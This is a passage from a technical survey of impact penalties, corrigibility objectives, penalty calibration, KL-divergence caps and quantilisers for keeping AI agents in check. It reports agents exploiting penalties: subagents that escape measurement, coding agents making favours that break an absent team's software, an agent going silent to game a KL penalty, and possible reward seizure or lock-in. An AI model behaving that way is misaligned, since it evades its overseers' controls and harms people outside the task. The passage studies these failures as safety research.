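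An AUP agent with a good enough model leaves its off-switch alone. A robot that aims to create and protect human power decides whether to do the same based on its own estimate of how useful it is, and if that estimate were wrong, people could not get rid of it. Its objective is also open-ended, since there is always more human power to create and protect. Measuring people's abilities closes the subagent loophole only by giving up much of the restraint that an impact penalty was supposed to provide.

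The power measure counts goals that people can achieve with the robot's help, so a population that depended on the robot for everything could still score as powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as though there were a small probability that it would start acting at random or even against people's power. The robot would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

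The scheme depends on the robot having a model that predicts what each person would do for every goal they might have. In the 2025 version, the modeled people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, with fixed beliefs about what others will do. They also expect the worst from any action that the robot has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose that last assumption to encourage the robot to make promises, rather than for its realism. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, in which people appear to have more power than they do. A subagent could then disempower people without lowering the robot's score, as long as the harm did not show up in the model.

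The experimental evidence comes from one gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the robot had no opportunity in this gridworld to gain power at the person's expense.

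Larger tests may be possible. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, increased empowerment outside small tabular worlds by steering an agent towards states from which it can carry out many skills. In Crafter, a survival game, their agent built a house. But they were increasing the agent's own empowerment, and it also gathered resources and altered its surroundings, as theory predicts. Estimating the power of millions of real people would be much harder.

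### Ranking safety above the task

Another response is to keep an impact penalty but stop relying on it alone. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five terms to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, they are:

1. Deference: the agent gains 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's answer, and loses 1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
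2. Switch access: it loses reward for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gains 1 if everything it tells the person is true and loses 1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses reward for changing a set of auxiliary scores.
5. The task reward, which can never be larger than $B$ or smaller than $-B$.

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that lower terms cannot outweigh higher ones. For the impact term, the condition is

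$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $c_{\min}$ is in effect the score for the smallest impact that the ranking has to prevent. If $B$ is 1 and $c_{\min}$ is −0.01, the weight on impact has to be more than 200 times the weight on the task. At that strength, the penalty works almost like the hard constraint that ruled out omelettes, because no task reward can justify an impact above the threshold.

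The impact term is also simpler than AUP's. It compares the auxiliary scores of the states the agent believes it is in before and after acting, and does not measure how well the agent could pursue each goal later. The no-op in this formula leaves the world as it was, so changes that would have happened anyway count as impact. When a commenter suggested a baseline in which no time passes, Armstrong replied that it would distort the comparison for anything that changes with time and would not prevent subagents.

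Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy has all the intended properties. The agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, and only then pursues the task. The proof does not assume that the person is rational or well informed. A second result, that people end up no worse off on average, assumes a vigilant person who shuts the agent down whenever its proposal looks worse than shutdown.

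The theorem for longer tasks allows for errors in learning and planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. It requires a safety margin for each of three comparisons between the terms, and every margin has to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total the terms can reach in a round. The margin for the impact term is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and so smaller than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, which also includes three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts this steeply gives a reward two steps away barely 1% of its face value. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but no choice of weights satisfies the condition above 1/9.

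The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the length of the task. It grows linearly with the agent's errors but not with the number of rounds, although Nayebi describes the failure probability simply as growing linearly in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary for a general audience. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten rounds, the formula multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion, so it guarantees nothing unless the error is less than about a billionth. The guarantee of net benefit over several rounds is weaker still, because it requires the task to yield at least $B$ in every safe round, and $B$ is the most that any round can yield.

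The design might work better than these bounds suggest. A commenter on the summary objected that an agent with ranked goals would attend only to the first, because it could nearly always do something to make that goal slightly more certain to be met. Nayebi replied that each safety term tests only a single step, and that the agent fully passes the first test by waiting for approval, which leaves it free to consider the rest. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that looked only one step ahead when applying those terms. One-step tests also cannot detect a long plan made of harmless-looking steps, so the person who approves each step would have to notice where the plan was heading.

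Nayebi handles subagents by assuming that when the agent uses its command for starting another agent, the new one receives the same five terms. This covers copies that a software agent launches openly, but not a machine that the agent assembles through ordinary actions, such as Armstrong's robot, unless somebody recognises it as an agent.

Checking every new machine would not fully solve the problem either. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, because someone could build an agent that causes harm only if a certain computer program eventually stops. Deciding every such case would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible to check an agent over a fixed number of steps, but a subagent programmed to wait until the check was over would pass.

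## Setting the strength of the penalty, and tests on language-model agents

Even a penalty that no agent could evade would need the right strength, λ. If λ is too low, the agent accepts side effects whenever they save it enough effort, and if it is too high, the agent stops doing useful work. Designers usually look for a value in between by trial and error. This is safe in a simulator but could be disastrous with a powerful system, because a designer may only learn that λ is too low when the agent causes harm.

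### Too weak and too strong

λ sets how much side effects matter, but it also converts units, since a penalty may count lost states or kilograms of waste while the task reward counts points. Turner and colleagues show that if a designer multiplies the task reward by ten, λ must also grow tenfold to keep the agent's behaviour the same. A value that worked for one task is therefore a poor guide to the next.

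A designer can also think of λ as a cap on impact, since Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a given λ behaves as if it were maximising its reward under some such cap. The cap may be easier to state than λ, but the designer still has to work out which λ matches it.

The gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation (AUP) show the effects of setting λ too high or too low. In the rooms with a goal square, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the square. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended every auxiliary goal, which made the scaled penalty exactly λ. The net reward was therefore $1-\lambda$, a loss of 0.2 when λ was 1.2. In the room with the box, the side effect returned when λ was low.

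No single value of λ, the strength of the penalty, worked across the rooms for the version of AUP that learned without a model. In the off-switch room, it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at that strength it could not finish its task in the other rooms with a goal.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent worked well at 0.1 and became more cautious at 0.5. As λ rose further, it stopped moving. These values can't be compared with those from the gridworlds, because the SafeLife version of the formula leaves out the scale. They found the useful range by training 15 agents at each value, which would be impossible if every failure caused real damage.

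### Starting strict and relaxing

Armstrong and Levinstein did not think it especially safe to start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weaken it in small steps until the AI does something useful. A designer might take a million steps while the AI still does nothing, and the next step might move λ, the strength of the penalty, past the safe range and into the dangerous one.

Lowering λ in small steps helps only if there is a range of values that are both safe and useful. Suppose an AI can do nothing, which earns no reward and has no impact, or choose between two plans. The useful plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and the dangerous plan earns 1 with an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.5. The dangerous plan beats the useful one only when λ is below 0.056, because it earns an extra 0.5 for an extra 9 units of impact. A designer who starts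 at 1 and keeps halving λ would pass through 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which are all safe and useful.

If the dangerous plan instead has an impact of only 1.5, it beats doing nothing as soon as λ falls below 0.67, when the useful plan is still not worth its penalty. Once λ is low enough to make the useful plan worthwhile, the dangerous plan scores higher. The AI therefore switches directly from doing nothing to the dangerous plan, however small the steps in λ. It chooses the useful plan first only if that plan earns more reward per unit of impact than the dangerous one.

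In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2020), turned this condition into a theorem about how much room for error a designer has. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any acceptable plan, and that the best and worst acceptable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward. If the largest acceptable impact counts as 1, the AI will choose an acceptable plan by the time λ has fallen to 0.3, and it cannot choose a catastrophic one until λ is below 0.1. If even the worst acceptable plan earns 0.4, the threshold for catastrophic plans drops to about 0.067.

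A designer who halves λ at each step cannot skip a safe range whose highest value is three times its lowest. This partly answers Lindner and colleagues, who warned that steps of a fixed size might always skip the safe range. But the designer has to know roughly how wide the range is.

The starting value of λ matters too, because the theorem concerns only ratios. If λ starts at 0.05 in the same example, a catastrophic plan may already be the best. TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time, so no step can more than double it.

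Turner's original proposal for AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, describes how an AI could measure this unit. The AI's designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip on request. The unit is the AI's estimate of how much using the device would change its attainable utilities. The AI divides every other impact by this unit and by its budget. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the AI will not take an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. An AI could loosen its budget by making paperclip production more disruptive, so the proposal also penalises any action that the AI expects to enlarge the unit.

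A commenter on TurnTrout's post preferred a hard cap, because a plan's reward could be large enough to outweigh any penalty. TurnTrout replied that the theorem already limits the reward to 1. A cap does have an advantage in the second example above, because a cap between 1 and 1.5 would lead the AI to choose the useful plan and no value of λ would.

The weakest assumption is that catastrophes have ten times the impact. TurnTrout concedes that designers would have to judge the ratio informally, though he thinks it is the right thing to reason about. The subagent loophole in AUP could make this assumption false, because a catastrophic plan that exploits the loophole has a small measured impact. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of plans, so a λ that was safe for one system may not be safe for a more capable one that can think of more plans.

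### Giving the task priority

Designers can avoid choosing λ by putting the task first and setting only a slack, $\delta$, which is the amount of expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes such a method. The agent first works out the best expected task reward it could get, $V^*$. Among all the policies that earn at least $V^*-\delta$, it then picks the one with the fewest or mildest side effects.

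In the earlier hallway example, going around the vase reduced the robot's task reward by 0.018, so the robot goes around it with a slack of 0.02 but breaks it with a slack of 0.01. The slack is in the same units as the task reward, so a designer can set it by asking how much delay users would accept in return for fewer side effects, without deciding how many points a vase is worth.

The agent does not know about side effects in advance, but learns them from feedback in which people or some other source penalise bad effects in proportion to their severity. The method also works when some side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can still make the trip and slow down as much as the slack allows. In another approach from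 their survey, the agent asks people which features of the world it may alter and stops work if it cannot avoid a forbidden change.

This method ranks the task above low impact, the reverse of Nayebi's ranking. The agent will injure someone if that is the only way to stay within the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore call the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. They argue that many side effects need fixing but are not serious enough to take a product off the market, and the method suits those. It does not protect against lock-in, because a system would take control if that best served its task.

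### Adjusting the strength while the agent works

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati generalise AUP with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from a group of evaluators, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number.

At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U$ for usefulness. One of the options is always a cautious default action, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each evaluator $i$ gives every action a score $q_i$, and the penalty adds up how far these scores differ from those for the default:

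$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $U-\lambda_t\Delta$. The evaluators don't have to agree on what the agent should do, because any large difference from the default raises the penalty.

After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the result was, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

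Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, and a safe action with a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe actions cancel one harmful one, so $\lambda$ stays level when one action in ten is harmful.

This leads to a guarantee. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the strength at which the agent always chooses the default. After $T$ steps, the average loss is at most

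$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

With $\bar\lambda=1$, $\lambda_0=0$, and $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, the limit is 21% after 100 steps and 11.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. The default action must never cause a loss, and for every other action, at least one evaluator must give a score different from the default's. If every evaluator scored a harmful action the same as the default, no value of $\lambda$ would deter it.

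The paper also constructs a worst case, in which the agent has a harmless default and one tempting harmful action. With the numbers above, it takes the harmful action 12 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it. Starting at $\bar\lambda$ would avoid this, but λ would then fall with every safe action, so the first harmful action might only be delayed.

The quality of the evaluators determines how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose a harmful action can be at most 5 points more useful than the default. If the evaluators' scores for every harmful action differ from their scores for the default by at least 10 points in total, the penalty's weight λ never has to exceed 0.5. If the difference can be as small as half a point, λ may have to reach 10, and the agent would then also give up many harmless actions.

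Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored its options on one concern, such as honesty or harm. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the option that broke the fewest ethical rules. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

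| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and stricter targets needed a stronger penalty. At the 15% target, the agent broke far fewer rules than the unpenalised agent and earned about as much reward, with a difference of 1.5 points that is well within the variation between runs. Following the rules may itself help the agent earn reward in this game. The stricter targets reduced reward somewhat, and an agent that always took the default earned about a third less than one with no penalty. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's harmful changes close to the chosen rate, though the agent solved fewer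 problems as a result.

The game also made the condition about the default easy to meet. The loss counted only violations beyond the fewest possible with the available options, so the default had a loss of zero by definition, even when every option hurt someone. In a job such as driving, the default would have to actually be safe.

### Agents that do each other favours

A penalty can also target harm to people who are absent. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two agents in a shared code repository and gave them separate tasks. Each could directly edit only its own files and had to send any other change through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, an agent that needed a change to the other's file could get it only if the other agent made it as a favour. The agents often helped each other, though nobody asked them to or rewarded them for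 it.

In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, although a safe alternative always existed. A favour counted as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing it fixed them. Across four models, 43.7% of favours on these tasks were harmful. The rate was almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

They then tried several remedies on one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of ten such tasks. One was a penalty for harming the absent team. Two others gave the agents feedback when the absent team's tests failed. One of these listed all the files the agents had just edited, and the other identified the exact change responsible. The last two columns of the table combine the first two.

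| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 43% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 54% |
| Feedback listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 61% |
| Feedback identifying the change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 69% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks in which a favour did harm. Choudhury and colleagues note that this was partly because the agents became less helpful, but harmless favours became more common, so most of the improvement came from agents choosing safer changes. The more precise feedback reduced harm by nearly as much and made the agents more helpful than before. This suggests that the agents lacked information about the absent team more than a reason to care about it.

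A strict rule worked like a penalty that is too strong. When the researchers told agents to edit only the files their own tasks required, the favours stopped, but the agents that needed help completed none of their tasks. When the researchers told agents only to send their requests to the reviewer, the share of harmful favours was still about 44%, because agents saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them anyway.

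These results come from one model and one version of the penalty, so they do not show how the trade-off changes with λ. The penalty was also much narrower than an impact penalty. It applied to a specific harm that the researchers could detect because the absent team had tests.

### Teaching agents what their tools change

Another approach is to tell an agent which of its actions are hard to undo. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels. A pure tool only calculates something, a read tool looks at data, a write tool makes a correctable change, and a destructive tool makes a permanent one. Sending an email is destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it.

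They call an agent's behaviour effect-safe if the agent gets the user's confirmation before every destructive action, reads data before changing it, and never repeats an action that would create a duplicate, such as a second copy of a meeting. A program can check these conditions by replaying the agent's actions against the labels, without a human or another model as judge. This approach has no λ to set, because the agent asks for permission instead of weighing the damage against the reward.

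Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. Training on examples of good behaviour raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of task and irrelevant tools. But the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to tools the model had not seen, because it had learned to ask before using tools with particular names. Adding labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

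Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model to avoid specific bad actions at the points where they occurred, but this added nothing to what it had learned from good examples. Although suppressing individual mistakes is different from penalising impact, the result is a reason to doubt that punishing bad actions will always teach an agent caution.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

All these tests measured harms that someone had defined in advance. MACHIAVELLI has 13 categories of ethical violation, the code repository had the absent team's tests, and the simulated office had labels on its tools. The tests didn't measure harms that nobody thinks to list, which impact penalties were supposed to help with.

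Calibrated Collective Oversight keeps some of that generality, because an evaluator can object to an action for a reason that the loss does not cover. But only the loss adjusts λ, so if an agent does damage that the loss leaves out, the system records a safe step and weakens the penalty. If the agent kept doing such damage, the evaluators' objections would restrain it less and less.

Random errors in measuring the loss average out over time, but a judge that consistently underestimates losses by 5 percentage points can leave the true average 5 points above the target. Delays matter less over long runs. If the system learns of each loss up to 50 steps late, the guarantee allows for 50 extra losses in total, which would add 50 percentage points to the average over 100 steps but only half a point over 10,000.

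The guarantee also covers only the average loss. A target of 1% permits 100 losses in 10,000 actions, and no single loss can count for more than 1, however much damage it does. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Lock-in is the clearest example of such a catastrophe. If an agent locked in an outcome, the system would record one loss and raise λ slightly for the next action, too late to prevent the lock-in.

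## Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

A divergence penalty depends on how unusual an agent's behaviour is, not on the effects of that behaviour. The agent therefore doesn't have to predict a world in which nobody switched it on, and the designer doesn't have to define a side effect or a subagent. An office worker almost never builds a robot and gives up control of it, so the penalty would discourage Armstrong's robot as soon as it started building one.

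The drawback is that the penalty depends on how unusual behaviour is, not how harmful it is. The trusted policy may be equally unlikely to produce a new cure and a new poison, in which case the agent would incur the same penalty for either. It would incur no penalty for harm that the trusted policy does just as often.

### The objective and its solution

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, the one the designer trusts. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

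$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward for an action and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so the reward can go inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

$$-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

with

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

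The agent cannot affect $\beta\log Z$, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference policy takes a certain action 1% of the time. That action earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the agent multiplies the action's weight by 2.7 and takes it 2.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it multiplies the weight by 148 and takes the action about 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it takes the action more than 99% of the time.

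The 60% is a compromise between copying the reference policy and always taking the rewarded action. With $\beta = 0.2$, those two policies would score 0.01 and 0.08 after the penalty, while the mixture scores 0.18.

The penalty rules out only actions that the reference policy never takes. Its protection against rare actions depends on the range of the reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no event more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. That factor is 148 when $\beta = 0.2$ but nearly 500 million when $\beta = 0.05$, so setting $\beta$ is much the same problem for designers as setting λ.

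### What a cap on divergence allows

A designer can also cap the divergence directly. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* (Bostock, 2024) proposed running a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker, trusted model such as GPT-4. At each step, the system mixes the two models' output probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as the cap permits.

The cap limits the system's effects on the world through a result called the data processing inequality. Nothing that happens after an action can make two policies easier to tell apart than their actions already were. If an event has probability $p$ under the trusted policy and $q$ under the combined one, and the cap is $d$, then

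$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le d$$

The table gives the highest $q$ this allows for two rare catastrophes. It also gives the largest rise in average reward that the cap allows, in standard deviations, if rewards are normally distributed under the trusted policy.

| Cap on total divergence | Possible rise in reward | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-trillion event |
|---|---|---|---|
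| 0.01 nats | 0.14 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.45 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 1.4 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 4.5 | 76% | 39% |

These limits are weak. With a cap of 1 nat, a catastrophe that the trusted policy would cause once in a million runs could happen in almost one run in ten. Making the trusted policy a million times safer reduces the limit only to between a third and a half of its previous value, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $p$. The system would reach these limits only if it used all the permitted divergence to make the catastrophe more likely, but a system with the wrong goal might do that. Bostock concedes that security measures that hold against the weaker model may therefore fail against the stronger one.

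The limits become even weaker over long sequences, because the divergence at each step adds to the total. For a language model, a cap of 0.01 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. Only about 28 nats are needed to make a one-in-a-trillion event certain. A designer who wants an effective limit has to cap the total, which leaves very little divergence for each token. Bostock expects the system to fail gracefully when it reaches that cap, because the trusted model then continues alone.

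A commenter on the post suggested instead restricting the powerful model to the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the trusted model's behaviour. This rules out many rare actions. But if the trusted model has 100 equally likely options, the rule excludes only two of them. A harmful plan can also consist entirely of ordinary steps.

### Quantilisers

KL divergence averages over everything the agent might do, so it can stay small even when one rare event becomes much more likely. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a stricter design, the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. With $q = 0.1$ and a distribution of human plans, it picks from the best tenth of the plans a person might make.

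No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most $1/q$, even for harms nobody anticipated. With $q = 0.1$, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe rises to at most one in 100,000.

The quantiliser's divergence from the trusted distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats. A system constrained only by a KL cap of 2.3 nats could raise the probability of the same catastrophe to about 20%. For normally distributed rewards, the quantiliser achieves an average gain of about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with up to about 2.1 under the KL cap. Choosing the quantiliser therefore reduces the average gain only slightly and makes the worst-case probability of the catastrophe 20,000 times lower.

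Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm earns more expected utility. *When to use quantilization* explains why simpler mixtures of reward and imitation lack this guarantee. An agent that maximises the sum of its reward and a bonus for likely actions settles on one action, so nothing limits the loss if all the hidden harm lies in that action. The KL-regularised objective is better in this respect because its solution spreads probability over many actions.

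How selective a quantiliser should be depends on how much hidden harm the trusted behaviour does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guaranteed performance as the quantiliser's average explicit reward minus $k/q$, where $k$ is an upper bound on the average hidden harm of the demonstrations. If the explicit reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $k$ is 0.05, plain imitation guarantees 0.45. A quantiliser with $q = 0.32$ guarantees 0.68, but the guarantee falls to 0.45 at $q = 0.1$ and to about −4 at $q = 0.01$.

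The guarantee also assumes that the explicit reward leaves out harms but no large benefits. If people's ordinary actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, the two can cancel in the demonstrations, and a quantiliser might keep the harms without the benefits. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He trained agents on three games with misleading rewards. One game rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when its real task was to hop along without falling. Quantilisers beat ordinary reward-maximising agents in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than an agent that simply imitated the human demonstrations. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of them, a pinball game,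 was the only game where the theoretical guarantees applied. The agents learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated real quantilisers.

Long tasks are a problem for quantilisers too. A quantiliser that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. It can avoid this by ranking whole plans, so that the factor $1/q$ applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that does this for tasks with many steps in reasonable computing time. Staying close to human plans can make a quantiliser less useful, because even the best 1% of human plans for a hard problem may not include one that works.

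An agent that seeks only an acceptable result might still build a maximiser because, as MIRI points out, handing the job to one would be a good way to get that result. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if such delegation is very improbable under the trusted distribution.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

So far the reference policy has been the trusted policy itself. In practice, nobody can write down how likely a careful person would be to take each action, so developers train a model to imitate people and use that model as the reference. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this substitution can undo the penalty's protection.

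Part of the problem is that an agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator and a large one from the people it imitates, even when the imitator is close to those people. Suppose people never take some disastrous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that takes the action 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the imitator, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

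The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could describe how people behave. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then discards those that contradict the data. For any program that predicts people well, and any simple event that has never happened, there is a second program that predicts the same behaviour until the event, and predicts that people will then act to maximise the agent's reward. No amount of past data can separate the two programs, because the event never occurs in it.

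The second program is longer, but only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If that takes 20 extra bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first program's. The agent therefore only has to wait for something new to happen. It can then switch to near-optimal behaviour, incurring a total penalty of about 14 nats however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, because an agent might get it by taking control of its own reward signal.

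More training data barely helps, because it affects the theorem's bound only through the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. That complexity rises as experience accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

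KL divergence is still better than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues also considered a cap on total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently. Under that cap, only actions that are optimal for the faulty reward become more likely, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so they tested the idea with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The more positive the student's replies were, the more reward the agent received. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and they capped the agent's total divergence from it at either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

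With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student did the same, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used most of its allowed divergence on the first few empty replies, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of them in. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay silent throughout, but it used nearly all of its allowed divergence trying. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

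A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens once in 22,000 conversations into something that happens every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. This supports the theory's claim that an agent exploits an imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also had only a handful of training runs, on a model now far behind the best.

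Imitators can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming more certain of their predictions away from the demonstrations, when they should become less certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, where they trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. If the imitator and the agent both choose actions from bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, with centres one unit apart, the divergence is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. As $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the penalty rises from 0.5 to 5,000, which pushes the agent towards the imitator's guess even though that guess may be poor.

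Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference policy that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, and their agents learned much better. That uncertainty gives an agent room to learn, but it also lets a capable agent with a bad reward do things no demonstrator would, and Cohen and colleagues' agent exploits it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, so the remaining 20% of the time it defers to a person.

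If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so capping the first also caps the second. If the demonstrators would never take an action, the correct hypothesis gives it a probability of zero, and the agent can't take it. The designer can make the set as likely as desired to contain the correct hypothesis by including less plausible ones, but a larger set leads to more requests for help. An earlier result shows that these requests become rare over time.

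This deals with the problem in theory, but nobody knows how to build it. The calculation is intractable, and the obvious approximation is to use a group of separately trained models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The remedy would also limit an agent to actions its demonstrators might take, which could rule out some of the most valuable results of superhuman intelligence.

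### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

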